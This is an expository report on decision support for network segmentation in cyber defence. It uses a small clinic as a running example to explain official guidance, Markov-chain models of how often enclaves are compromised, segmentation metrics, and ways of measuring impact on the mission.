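# Automated decision support for cyber defence, with network segmentation as the case

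## Network segmentation and the choices it leaves to operators

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so that an intruder who enters one part cannot easily reach the rest. Security agencies have recommended it for more than a decade, but the operator must still decide how many parts to make, which devices to put in each, and which traffic to let through. A restriction that stops an intruder can also stop a member of staff, so these choices affect the mission, which is the work the network supports. Researchers have therefore written programs that propose a division of the network and score it for its security and its effect on the mission. The operator can then accept, change or reject the proposal.

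### How an intruder enters and spreads

A small clinic might have ten devices: six office computers, a server for the patient database, a server for the public website, an ultrasound machine and a security camera. All ten share a flat network, in which each device can send traffic to every other.

An attack on the clinic would probably begin with something ordinary, such as a receptionist opening an attachment in a fraudulent email, which starts the attacker's software on her computer. The computer may hold little of value, but the attacker can use it to look for other devices on the network. Spreading from the first compromised device to others is called lateral movement. The US National Security Agency (NSA) described its usual course in an October 2013 fact sheet, *Limiting Workstation-to-Workstation Communication*. The attacker may find poorly protected shared folders or, more commonly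 on Windows networks, use a method called pass-the-hash. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and some systems accept it in place of the password, so the attacker can log in elsewhere without learning the password. The attacker moves from computer to computer until one yields an administrator's credentials, which give access to the whole network, including the clinic's patient database, even though nobody attacked the database server from outside.

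Now suppose the clinic divides its network into four enclaves. An enclave is a group of devices that can all reach, and be reached from, the same places. The office computers form one enclave, the website server another and the database server a third. The ultrasound machine and the camera go into the fourth, mostly because the clinic is unsure where else to put them. Between the enclaves the clinic installs firewalls, devices or programs that block any traffic their rules do not allow. The public can reach only the website. The office computers can reach the Internet, and can reach the database only through the patient records application. That application is a service, which is software through which one enclave, or the Internet, can communicate with another enclave.

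The receptionist's infected computer is now a much worse starting point for the attacker. To break into the database server, the attacker has to find a flaw in the records application, because the firewall blocks every other route. Wagner, Şahin and colleagues make the same comparison in general form in *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*. Their first example network is a single enclave with some number of services open to the Internet. Their second has four enclaves. Three face the Internet and divide the same services among them, while the fourth is reachable only from those three, through one additional service. The attacker has as many ways in from the Internet as before, but needs another exploit to reach each further enclave.

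Segmentation therefore delays intruders more than it prevents break-ins, and its value depends on what the defender does with the extra time. The defender can patch a service, which means installing a corrected version so that a known flaw no longer works. The defender can also cleanse an enclave, which means restoring its devices to a known good state and so removing an intruder who is already there. Wagner and colleagues count the rates of patching and cleansing as part of the design, alongside the enclaves and the services that connect them. This is sensible, because if the clinic leaves a known flaw in its records application for six months, the firewall in front of the database will let the attack through as permitted traffic.

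Another limit of segmentation is that, however the enclaves are arranged, a rule that lets the receptionist open patient records through the application also lets an attacker with her login open them.

Even so, a missing boundary can lead to serious damage. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target. Criminals obtained the login of a heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to the corporate network to monitor energy use and temperatures. They then put malicious software on the payment systems and stole the details of about 40 million cards. The contractor needed some network access, but not a route to the payment systems. Relying on public reports and a Senate committee's analysis, NSA concludes that segmentation and access control would probably have prevented the contractor's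 login from being used to reach those systems.

### What the official guidance recommends

NSA's 2013 advice contained two forms of segmentation. The first, set out in *Segregating Networks and Functions*, separates networks by function. Ideally each functional area has its own servers, storage, routers and switches, so that the equipment for financial transactions, for instance, has no physical connection to the equipment behind the public website. NSA also recommended separation in software. Many organisations rely on virtual local area networks, which make one set of switches behave like several networks, but NSA warned that attackers can get around these. It preferred a stricter variant, the private virtual network, which also stops devices on the same subnet from contacting one another.

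The other form is to limit traffic between workstations, the computers people use at their desks. In the clinic, the six office computers could no longer contact one another, but each could still use the records application. According to NSA, staff would hardly notice, because modern offices share files through servers and rarely directly between workstations. An administrator can set this up by sending firewall rules to every Windows computer from a central point, and can allow exceptions for services people need. *Limiting Workstation-to-Workstation Communication* adds that unusual traffic is easier to spot when there are fewer permitted paths.

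NSA's *IAD's Top 10 Information Assurance Mitigation Strategies*, from November 2013, lists limiting traffic between workstations third and separating networks by function tenth. Separating networks by function requires much more knowledge of the organisation. An administrator can block traffic between workstations in much the same way at a clinic, a bank or a ministry. To separate a network by function, somebody has to know what the functions are, which devices serve each one, and what traffic has to cross between them for the work to continue.

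Later guidance develops both ideas further and renames them. NSA's 2024 guidance compares macrosegmentation to separating the departments of a company, so someone in the IT department should not be able to reach the accounting department's part of the network. Microsegmentation separates resources within a department, so colleagues can reach each other's only when their work requires it. The finest microsegmentation gives individual devices or programs their own traffic rules.

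In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust*, guidance for federal civilian agencies that other organisations can also use. It belongs to a wider approach called zero trust, in which the designer assumes that intruders are already inside the network and blocks every connection that no rule expressly allows. The rules can be based on more than a device's address. For example, the same employee might have one level of access from a known work computer during office hours and another from an unknown device abroad at night. The boundary of a segment can therefore change from moment to moment.

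CISA divides the work into four phases. The organisation first chooses which resources to segment, then identifies everything those resources depend on. Third, it compares possible policies and selects one. Finally, it tests the policy and deploys it, preferably after a period in permissive mode, when the software reports violations without blocking them. A forgotten dependency then triggers an alert instead of breaking a system. One organisation that CISA worked with first separated large areas, such as the data centre and the users, then moved on to finer segments, starting with one that was easy to convert so that its staff could learn.

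The central choice is how finely to segment the network. According to CISA, fine segments limit lateral movement but are hard to develop, deploy and maintain, while coarse segments are easier to manage but may need extra protection and monitoring. CISA leaves each organisation to decide by its own criteria, such as security and ease of maintenance, and offers no method for weighing them against each other. It promised a technical guide for implementation teams. A 2026 addition to the series dealt with a different subject, the secure connection of branch offices, remote staff and cloud services, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption*.

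### Why judgement alone struggles

Wagner and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory observe that administrators must rely on their own judgement, and that even a small network allows very many designs. A calculation for the clinic shows how many.

An operator can group three devices into enclaves in five ways: all together, all apart, or any one apart from the other two. Ten devices can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. The operator also has to decide which enclaves may open connections to which others. Four enclaves have 4 × 3 = 12 one-way connections between them, each of which the operator can permit or forbid, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of permitted traffic. If the Internet counts as a fifth party, there are 20 connections and more than a million patterns.

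Of the 115,975 groupings of the clinic's devices, 34,105 have exactly four enclaves. Multiplying that by 4,096 gives about 140 million combinations, not counting the choice of services or the rates of patching and cleansing. Some of these combinations are equivalent in practice, since two enclaves with free traffic between them and identical rules elsewhere act as one. Full microsegmentation puts each of the ten devices in its own enclave. This allows only one grouping, but its 90 one-way connections can be set in 2⁹⁰ ways, which is roughly a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

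With numbers this large, checking every design is impossible. People may still choose well, because a competent administrator never considers most of the possibilities. A few rules of thumb, such as not opening the patient database to the whole Internet, eliminate millions of designs at once.

The sensible designs that remain are harder to compare. The clinic could keep the ultrasound machine with the office computers that display its images, or give it its own enclave, which would add another service to patch and another set of rules to maintain. It could let the website write appointments directly to the database, or have a receptionist copy them across. These choices also depend on one another, because a separate enclave is less useful if the service leading into it goes unpatched for months. A person can reason carefully about two or three such designs but would struggle with several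 hundred.

A faster search does not solve the separate problem of missing information. Wagner and colleagues point out that many organisations do not know exactly which devices and programs support their mission, and so cannot estimate what a given restriction would break.

### How well organisations segment in practice

Recent evidence comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in segmentation. Forescout, which sells tools for identifying network devices and segmenting networks, analysed 47,700 real network segments in several industries. Muncaster (2026) reported the results in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*. Forescout sorted devices into four categories: ordinary IT, connected everyday devices (such as cameras), medical devices, and operational technology (equipment that controls physical processes). The average segment held 54 devices.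 Of the segments, 62% contained one category of device, 29% contained two, and 9% contained three or more.

The results were much worse for the equipment that most needs protection. Only 6% of segments with medical devices, and 13% of those with operational technology, contained nothing else. Cameras had a segment to themselves in 2% of cases and typically shared one with workstations and servers. The clinic's fourth enclave, which contains an ultrasound machine and a camera, is typical by this measure. In early 2025 the Akira ransomware group used a poorly segmented camera to bypass the security software on a victim's computers.

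Forescout benefits when its customers decide that their networks need work, and its count shows only which devices share a segment, not whether the network is badly designed. An ultrasound machine may share a segment with a workstation because the workstation has to read its images. A list of the devices in a segment also doesn't show whether further rules limit the traffic between them. The figures are good evidence that mixed segments are common, but weaker evidence of how many an intruder could exploit.

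There is less evidence on whether segmentation is worthwhile. Akamai, which sells microsegmentation software, found that organisations that had segmented most of their critical assets contained ransomware 11 hours faster than those that had segmented only one, according to Dark Reading's *NSA's Zero-Trust Guidelines Focus on Segmentation*. The more segmented organisations probably also have more staff and better monitoring, which may explain some of the difference.

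The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no product to sell. Its *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that 17 had not fully addressed the selected federal guidance as of August 2026. Officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things. GAO examined plans, not networks, so its finding supports Forescout's only indirectly, but it suggests that even organisations ordered to make this change find it hard to plan.

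### Decision support, detection and automatic response

A decision support system is a program that proposes or ranks actions and leaves the decision to a person. Wagner and colleagues place their program in this field, which they describe as young, with only a handful of earlier studies on topics as varied as insurance premiums and security investment. They also call the program fully automated, which could mislead readers. It generates and evaluates designs without human help, but a person still has to decide whether to build the design it proposes.

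Decision support is easy to confuse with attack detection and automatic response, which security teams also use. A scenario in NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, part of the agency's current zero trust guidelines, helps to separate them. An organisation has mapped the traffic on its network, and a routine review reveals a device trying to reach data outside its designated scope. Software blocks the connection and raises an alert. Analysts also study the maps for places where more segmentation would help. The alert is attack detection because it warns people that something may be wrong. The block is automatic response because it takes effect before anyone has considered it. Decision support would be a program that used the same maps to propose two new enclaves, with an estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of each.

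Decision support differs from automatic response in who decides, and the same program can be used for either. If the operator lets it apply its own recommendations without review, it is acting as an automatic response system. CISA's term "policy decision point" is confusing here because the software it refers to grants or refuses each access request by applying rules that people have already chosen.

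Decision support covers two different jobs. The first is advising on a lasting design for the network, meant to serve for months or years. The operator can take weeks to decide, run long simulations, try the rules in permissive mode and reverse them if they disrupt work. A good design holds up across the many attacks that might come. The second is advising during an attack, when the operator faces one intruder, whose position they may know only roughly, and a choice such as whether to disconnect the patient database while doctors are using it. The operator may have only minutes to decide and no opportunity for a trial.

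The earlier decision limits the later one. If the clinic never put a firewall between its office computers and its database, it has no boundary to close when an attack begins and can only switch systems off. In July 2026, CISA and allied agencies applied this reasoning to critical infrastructure. They advised organisations to build dedicated isolation points into their operational technology, so that they can contain an attack and still deliver essential services (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*).

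## Estimating how often each part of a network is compromised

Ranking the clinic's possible designs requires a measure of how secure each one is. Wagner and colleagues use the share of time that an intruder holds each enclave, averaged over all the enclaves. The underlying model comes from their own laboratory, and *A Model of Network Porosity* (Riordan, Lippmann and colleagues, 2016) describes it in full. In that paper, porosity means how easily an attack moves through a network over time.

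### From a software flaw to a compromised enclave

In the model, each service goes through a cycle. It starts with no known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. After a while somebody discovers one, and perhaps a second before anyone repairs the first. Attackers start work on an exploit, a working method of attack, as soon as a vulnerability becomes known. Once they have the exploit, they can use it at every opportunity until a patch removes all the service's known vulnerabilities at once and the cycle starts again.

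An enclave is either clean or compromised, and cleansing returns it to the clean state. The Internet counts as an enclave that is always compromised. For an attacker to get from the clinic's office computers to its database server, the records application must have a vulnerability, the firewall must let the office computers reach the application, and the attacker must have an exploit that no filter stops. The attacker also needs an opportunity. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a server at any time but must wait for somebody to open a malicious file to exploit one in a PDF reader, so Riordan and colleagues give flaws of the second kind a longer average wait.

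The routes in the model differ from the physical cabling. An infected attachment may pass through the clinic's mail server without harming it and run only on the receptionist's computer. Riordan and colleagues record this as a direct route from the Internet to the office enclave. They treat a USB stick carried to a disconnected network the same way.

All these events happen at random times, and the modeller sets only the average interval between events of each kind. The chance of an event in the next hour does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. Such a stream of events is a Poisson process. The whole model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which can change state at any moment and whose next change depends only on its present state.

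The rate of an event is one divided by its average interval. Write T(comp) for the average time an attacker needs to compromise a clean enclave. Each service offers a separate way in, so the rates add up:

1/T(comp) = 1/T(service 1) + 1/T(service 2) + … + 1/T(service N)

If an enclave has two services, and each alone would let an attacker in after 120 days on average, the combined rate is 1/120 + 1/120 = 1/60, or one compromise in 60 days. Write T(clean) for the average time between cleansings. When both rates are constant, the enclave's long-run share of time in the compromised state is

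P = T(clean) / (T(comp) + T(clean))

The security risk of a design with n enclaves is the plain average of these shares:

risk = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. In practice the rates vary, because a service is only sometimes exploitable and an inner enclave is in danger only while an enclave next to it is compromised. Wagner and colleagues therefore simulate the events and count how long each enclave stays compromised. Riordan and colleagues have the simulation record every compromise, including the enclave the attack came from and the service it exploited, so an operator could also see which route attackers use most and how long they take to reach the database.

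### What an inner enclave gains

Suppose attackers compromise an Internet-facing outer enclave an average of 60 days after each cleansing. If the operator cleanses it every 365 days on average, it is compromised for 365/425 of the time, or 86%. If the operator cleanses it every 30 days on average, the share falls to 30/90, or 33%.

A second, inner enclave has the same two rates, but attackers can reach it only through the outer one. Each enclave is either clean or compromised, so the pair has four possible conditions. Over a long period the network enters each condition as often as it leaves it, which gives equations that can be solved by hand. With cleansing every 30 days, both enclaves are clean 61.5% of the time, only the outer one is compromised 25.6% of the time, only the inner one 5.1%, and both together 7.7%. The inner enclave is therefore compromised 5.1 + 7.7 = 12.8% of the time.

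Multiplying 33% by 33% would give 11%, which is too low because the two enclaves are not independent. An intruder in the inner enclave must have come through the outer one. The 5.1% also matters in practice, because the outer enclave is already clean again for two-fifths of the time that the inner one is compromised. An operator who removes the intruder from the receptionist's computer and stops looking may leave the same intruder on the database server.

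| Average time between cleansings | Outer enclave compromised | Inner enclave compromised | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 13% | 0.23 |
| 365 days | 86% | 83% | 0.84 |

With yearly cleansing, the inner enclave is compromised almost as often as the outer one. The attacker still needs an extra step to reach it, but has most of a year to take that step and then stays for another year. In this model, segmentation protects an enclave over the long run only if defenders regularly remove intruders.

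The example also assumes that an attacker needs a separate exploit for the inner enclave. Riordan and colleagues give all copies of a service the same vulnerabilities at the same time, wherever they run. If the clinic uses the same remote login software at both boundaries, an attacker with an exploit for the outer copy can reuse it on the inner one, so the second boundary adds little delay.

### Weaknesses of the plain average

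Suppose the clinic keeps all ten of its devices in the outer enclave and cleanses that enclave every 30 days. The clinic's risk score is 0.33. If it then adds an empty inner enclave, protected as in the example, the score falls to 0.23, the average of 0.33 and 0.13, although every device is as exposed as before. More empty enclaves of the same kind would bring the score closer to 0.13.

This matters because Wagner and colleagues' program searches for low scores and can split enclaves, and the formula ignores what each enclave contains. Their separate penalty for additional enclaves discourages adding them needlessly but does not correct the security figure.

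One remedy is to weight each enclave by the number of devices in it. The empty enclave then has zero weight, and the score stays at 0.33. But if the clinic moves its database server into the inner enclave, the score only falls to 0.31, because the server is one device in ten. Weighting by value better reflects the server's importance. If the clinic decides that the database accounts for 80% of what it has to lose, the same move lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.17.

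The laboratory's other work already contains this idea. In *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*, Lippmann and Riordan (2016) multiply the value of the assets under attack by the probability that the attack succeeds. They acknowledge that, outside fraud and theft, people usually have to assign the value subjectively. This is a real drawback, since two managers at the clinic could disagree about the 80%. But the plain average also involves a judgement about value, because it treats the patient database and an empty enclave as equally valuable, which nobody at the clinic would accept.

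Riordan and colleagues also assign value to resources, such as files or the ability to submit a purchase order. In their simulation, attackers who control an enclave with access to a resource take some of its value whenever an opportunity to steal arises. The main output is the expected loss over a chosen period. An empty enclave gives access to no resources, so adding one does not change the expected loss.

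Their version also addresses a problem that weighting enclaves cannot solve. The share of time compromised is about the same for one 36-day intrusion as for 36 one-day intrusions. That may be reasonable for a service that has to stay available, but not for patient records, because an intruder can copy all of them in the first hour and cleansing does not undo the theft. Riordan and colleagues let the modeller decide how much value each theft takes, so intellectual property can lose its full value at once while a payment account with a withdrawal limit loses it gradually.

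### The age of the data

The intervals in Wagner and colleagues' case study describe a single representative service, and every service in the study uses them.

| Event | Average interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A new vulnerability in a service | 65 days | Records from 2000–2007 |
| A patch, at best | 25 days after the vulnerability | Records from 2001–2006 |
| Development of an exploit | 5 days after the vulnerability | Midpoint of ranges in the same research |
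| Use of the exploit | 5 days after development | The researchers' estimate |
| Cleansing, at the start | 365 days | One espionage group's average stay |
| Cleansing, at most | 7 days | Assumption |

The 65-day figure comes from the most vulnerable product of each leading software company, with severe flaws counting for more than mild ones. Wagner and colleagues had to estimate how soon attackers use an exploit, because organisations rarely share records of their break-ins. The cleansing interval comes from a 2013 study of the state-sponsored group APT1, which stayed in its victims' networks for about a year on average and in some cases for four years.

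Attackers have become much faster since the end of the 2000s data, or at least since 2018. Google's threat researchers measure the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, the first attack comes before the patch is released. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the same estimate for 2025, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

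The old settings are already harsher than this. They assume that attackers use a flaw about 10 days after it is disclosed and that the patch takes at least 25 days, so the attack comes about 15 days before the patch. The research behind the settings found exploits about 8 days before disclosure, but Wagner and colleagues' model starts at disclosure and so leaves out these earlier attacks.

The security company VulnCheck instead measures the delay from when a flaw receives its public identification number, known as a CVE. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws with a first report of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 29% in 2025. But the median delay fell from 120 days to 80, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research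 Shows* (2026) reports. CVE publication is an imperfect starting point because some flaws appear in a public advisory and then come under attack before they receive a CVE, as VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

Even so, VulnCheck's distribution looks very different from the model's. In the model, attackers take an average of 5 days to develop an exploit and 5 to use it, so nearly all attacks on unpatched flaws would begin within a month of publication. In VulnCheck's count, 39% began within a month and 30% began more than a year after publication. A single average interval cannot describe both flaws that attackers exploit on the first day and flaws they first exploit years later on servers that nobody has updated.

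Newer figures would change the results little if they showed faster attackers, because attackers in the model are already fast, but a great deal if they showed slower patching. With the published settings and patching every 30 days, where the case study starts, a service spends 65 days on average without a known flaw and then 30 days with one. In six cases out of seven, the exploit arrives before the patch. The service is therefore exploitable about 27% of the time. If attackers had an exploit as soon as a flaw became known, the share would rise only to 32%. If the operator took 90 days to patch, it would rise to 55%.

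The assumption that matters most is that every vulnerability leads to an exploit unless a patch comes first. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number newly published. If only 1.4% of a service's vulnerabilities were ever exploited, the service would have a new one of these about every 13 years and would be exploitable about 0.5% of the time. That is surely too optimistic for a popular Internet-facing product, since attackers prefer such products and VulnCheck can count only the exploitation that somebody noticed. But the range from 0.5% to 27% is far wider than differences in the speed of attack could produce.

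Mandiant's median time from break-in to detection has also changed, from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage cases, and nearly 400 days for intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a tool that hides in network equipment. In the model's distribution the average is about 1.44 times the median, so medians of 14 and 122 days correspond to averages of 20 and 176 days. An enclave that attackers compromise after 60 days would then be compromised 25% of the time with the shorter average and 75% with the longer one. These percentages are lower bounds, because intruders are removed only after they are detected. The clinic's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether it expects ordinary criminals or spies, and an average over both would be inaccurate for either.

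Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee, accounted for another 11%. Riordan and colleagues suggest representing trust between devices, such as a login that works on several of them, as a service that nobody ever patches. Wagner and colleagues' case study uses the same rates of flaws and patches for every service, so it does not separately model an attacker who logs in.

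### Why the published scores look too low

The published scores also seem too low for the published settings. Wagner and colleagues report a risk of 0.670 for an undivided network cleansed once a year and patched every 30 days. The case study starts with 15 services facing the Internet. If each is exploitable 27% of the time, about four are exploitable at any moment, so an attacker would be back within days of each cleansing and the enclave would be compromised about 99% of the time. The program can remove services as it searches, but even with a single service the figure would be above 80%. The gap is wider for a design with nine enclaves, which scored 0.165 with cleansing every 351 days. As the two-enclave example showed, yearly cleansing should leave even the inner enclaves compromised most of the time.

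Short simulation runs could explain the difference. Every run starts with clean enclaves and flawless services, and the paper does not give the number of simulated days each run lasts. If a run ends early, the score mainly reflects how long the attacker takes to first arrive, which is the period when segmentation works best. Riordan and colleagues guard against this by letting the simulated attack run for a long time before counting losses, so that the attacker may already be inside. They also warn that a simulation can appear to have settled when it has not. Until somebody repeats the case study with longer runs, it is safer to use its scores as a rough ranking of designs than as estimates of how often a real network would be compromised.

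### Attack graphs

An older method, the attack graph, traces the steps an attacker could take on a particular network. Each point in the graph is a position the attacker could hold, such as control of the receptionist's computer, and each arrow is a step to another position. If the clinic's records application has an unpatched flaw, the graph contains a chain from the Internet to the receptionist's computer and on to the database server, but that chain disappears once the clinic patches the application.

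Riordan and colleagues describe attack graphs as a worst-case analysis for one point in time, and they built their model for a different purpose. Its result would be the same on both days, because it depends on how often flaws appear in such an application and how soon the clinic usually repairs them. This makes the model a better basis for a design that has to last for years, since nobody knows which flaws will be discovered next spring. The attack graph is more useful for choosing what to patch this afternoon, because it shows which flaw is on which device.

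The two methods also need different information. Building an attack graph requires knowing what runs on each device, what flaws it has and what it can reach. Riordan and colleagues worked with whole enclaves partly because such data are hard to obtain, and they call the requirements of a full probabilistic attack graph unrealistic. Their method is less detailed as a result, since one infected office computer puts the whole office enclave in the compromised state.

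Mitchell (2016), in *Refining the Foundations for Cyber Zone Defense*, tries to use only data that most organisations could collect. His model, from Sandia National Laboratories, begins with an insider, willing or tricked, and calculates how likely an arbitrary device is to be compromised. The probability that an exploit exists is the share of scanned devices found to be vulnerable. The porosity between zones is the share of network ports, the numbered channels for different kinds of traffic, that are open. The model can also give more weight to ports that attackers have often used. An administrator could measure both shares with an ordinary scan. But Mitchell leaves the effects of time and the repair of devices to future work, so his model cannot compare monthly with yearly cleansing.

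Attackers in all of these models follow fixed rules. In Riordan and colleagues' model, the modeller sets the average attack rate for each service or route in advance. The attacker keeps to those rates and does not learn from failed attacks or switch to targeting the patient database.

### Counting the permitted connections

A recent proposal does without attackers altogether. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, argues that security teams lack a single, simple number for how segmented a network is, and defines one. It is the share of device pairs that the rules forbid to communicate directly:

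segmentedness = 1 − (permitted pairs / all possible pairs)

The clinic's ten devices form 45 pairs. On the flat network, all of them can communicate, so the segmentedness is 0. In the design with four enclaves, the six office computers form 15 permitted pairs among themselves and six more with the database server. The ultrasound machine and the camera form another pair. If the firewalls permit no other internal traffic, the segmentedness is 1 − 22/45 = 0.51. Blocking traffic between the office computers, as the NSA recommended in 2013, would raise it to 0.84.

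Large networks have too many pairs of devices to test them all. Ten thousand devices, for example, form almost 50 million pairs. Dube shows that a random sample of 97 pairs is enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, the share of pairs permitted to connect, whatever the size of the network. For each pair, a tester tries several kinds of connection and counts the pair as permitted if any of them works. Dube checked the method on artificial networks and on records of real traffic from five organisations' networks. In each case, the average estimate over 1,000 repeated samples was very close to the true value.

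Unlike the Markov model, segmentedness doesn't require guessing how often flaws appear, because a tester can measure it on the existing network. A falling score from one quarter to the next would show that exceptions to the rules are accumulating. But Dube deliberately ignores which pairs are permitted. Suppose the clinic blocks traffic between the ultrasound machine and the camera and opens a connection from the public website to the patient database. There are still 22 permitted pairs and the score is still 0.51, although attackers now have a much shorter route to the records. A connection limited to one application also counts the same as an unrestricted one.

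Dube acknowledges that the measure leaves out movement through several devices in turn, but recommends it as a direct proxy for the difficulty of lateral movement. The clinic's example shows why this recommendation goes too far. The score can also be inflated, much like the plain average over enclaves. If the clinic adds an idle device that may not communicate with anything, the number of device pairs rises from 45 to 55 while the number permitted to communicate stays at 22, so the score rises from 0.51 to 0.60.

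One of the earlier measures Dube reviews, by Tyagi and Murugesan, accounts for an attacker moving through several devices. For every pair of machines, it estimates how likely an attacker on one is to reach the other within a set number of steps, then averages these estimates. Dube objects that the result depends on assumptions about the attacker and on the number of steps, and that the calculation requires a lot of computation on large networks. However, the measure would reflect the new connection between the clinic's website and its database, because that connection would shorten several routes.

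The small sample's margin of 0.1 in either direction is too wide to reliably tell some networks apart. In the real traffic records that Dube used, 10% of pairs were in contact in the densest network and less than 2% in the fifth densest. Dube notes that rules usually permit more connections than a few days of traffic reveal, so the difference might be larger in a test of the rules themselves. But one dangerous connection may be enough for an attacker, and a sample of 97 pairs out of 50 million would almost certainly miss it.

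## Measuring what a defence does to the mission

Blocking one more connection never worsens the clinic's segmentedness or the share of time that intruders hold each enclave, even if staff need that connection for their work. To decide whether the block is worthwhile, the operator also needs an estimate of mission impact, the change in the mission's speed, completeness or quality that an attack or a defence causes.

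### Harm from attacks and harm from defences

If ransomware locks the clinic's patient database, doctors have to work without records or send patients home. A defence reduces this harm by making successful attacks rarer, shorter or less widespread, but it also does some harm itself. A firewall rule may block traffic that a member of staff needs. Cleansing takes a computer out of use while somebody restores it. Separate enclaves create extra work, such as requesting exceptions to the rules or carrying files by hand. The total is

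mission impact = harm from attacks that still succeed + harm from the defence

and the design with the fewest successful attacks may not have the lowest total.

Damaging attacks are rare, so an operator usually has to estimate their harm from a model. The harm from a firewall rule occurs every working day, so the operator can often measure it in a trial or ask the staff about it.

*Decision Support for Mission-Centric Cyber Defence* (Javorník, Komárková and Husák, 2019) describes a security team that drops the traffic of an infected system and so interrupts a critical system, because the team did not know that the critical system depended on the infected one. According to the paper's survey, Lee and colleagues had by 2002 distinguished three kinds of harm: damage from an undetected attack, disruption from responding to a real attack, and disruption from responding to harmless traffic by mistake.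 Later models choose a response by comparing the damage it prevents with the disruption it causes. But Javorník and colleagues note that one of these models needs a complete description of every service and its dependencies, and that another needs too much human input to work on a large network.

### Mission maps

A mission map records which tasks depend on which devices, services and connections. In the clinic, issuing a prescription depends on an office computer, the records application, the database server and the connections between them. Watching the car park depends on the camera and the computer that shows its picture. From these two entries, an operator can see that blocking traffic between the camera and the database server would affect neither task, while blocking the office computers from the records application would stop prescriptions. In *Assessing Mission Performance for Technology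 Reliant Missions*, DeMoes, Nguyen and colleagues also record the people who perform each task and the data they need.

Many organisations have no such map, mainly because making one takes so much work. DeMoes and colleagues (2020) say that a full map is rarely available in time. They cite a 2015 survey that found people can map a mission well by hand, but no tool could automate the whole job. They also describe the available maps as either too static to stay useful or too general to support firm conclusions.

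The size of the organisation adds to the difficulty. Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, consider it impractical to assess every system and every mission across the US Air Force, because each system is complex and has an enormous number of potential vulnerabilities. Knowledge is also divided between managers, who know which work matters most, and the security team, which knows the network. Neither may know that the ultrasound machine needs a shared folder on the receptionist's computer. Javorník and colleagues found that security teams do not always know all their organisation's missions, let alone their priorities.

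An operator can save effort by mapping only the most important work. Military researchers use "mission assurance" to mean starting from the mission instead of from each system in turn. *Prioritising Mission Survivability Through Defensive Cyber Operations* (Sobb and Turnbull, 2026) applies this approach to air missions, where losing one essential component can affect whether the aircraft survive.

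### The Lincoln Laboratory simulation

*Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations* (Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of two NSA recommendations: separating networks by function and limiting traffic between workstations. The study simulates a 250-device network that supports a military air operations centre, where staff turn flight requests into final flight plans. Each plan passes through three people and three database servers. Each person needs one day of uninterrupted work, so a plan takes three days if nothing goes wrong. Several teams work at the same time and share the servers.

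The calculation has three stages. On a private testbed, the researchers used data on real vulnerabilities and exploits to estimate how likely an attacker is to have penetrated each enclave. A second model then estimates how the infection spreads inside the enclave:

I(t) = I(0) × e^(βNt)

I(t) is the number of infected devices after t days, N is the number of devices in the enclave, and β is the rate of spread. The attacker starts with one device, so I(0) = 1. With β = 0.00034, the number of infected devices doubles about every 8 days in an enclave of 250 devices but only about every 41 days in an enclave of 50. The formula therefore favours small enclaves. The researchers tried nine values of β. They say the fastest attackers can infect the whole network in less than 30 days, but by their formula this takes about 40 days even at the highest value of β.

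The last stage simulates the missions. At the start of each run, the program randomly chooses which devices are compromised and for how long, whereas the laboratory's Markov model starts with a clean network. A compromised device is out of use until the defender has cleansed it, and the mission waits if somebody needs that device. This model suits ransomware better than espionage, since a spy who copies flight plans would not delay the mission.

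The researchers measured two things from 1,500 runs, in which 1,000 time units make up a simulated day. The security index is the average share of time that the mission's devices are available. Mission delay is the average time that a mission is delayed by compromised devices and by cleansing them.

On the undivided network, mean availability was 0.852 and mean delay was 9,030 units, or about nine days. Dividing the network by function into four enclaves raised availability to 0.968 and cut the delay to 378 units, or about nine hours. Both networks had ten services open to the Internet. The standard deviation of availability also fell, from 0.157 to 0.001, and that of delay fell from 13,701 units to 1,271.

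The mean delay on the undivided network would have been longer if every run had not been stopped at 30,000 units. Any mission unfinished by then was recorded as 30,000 units late, and this happened in many runs. If 30% of runs had the maximum delay and the others had none, the mean would be 9,000 units and the standard deviation about 13,750, almost exactly the published figures. So most missions on the undivided network probably finished more or less on time, while nearly a third were still unfinished after a month. For a commander, that is very different from a nine-day delay to every mission.

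### Five designs and their combined scores

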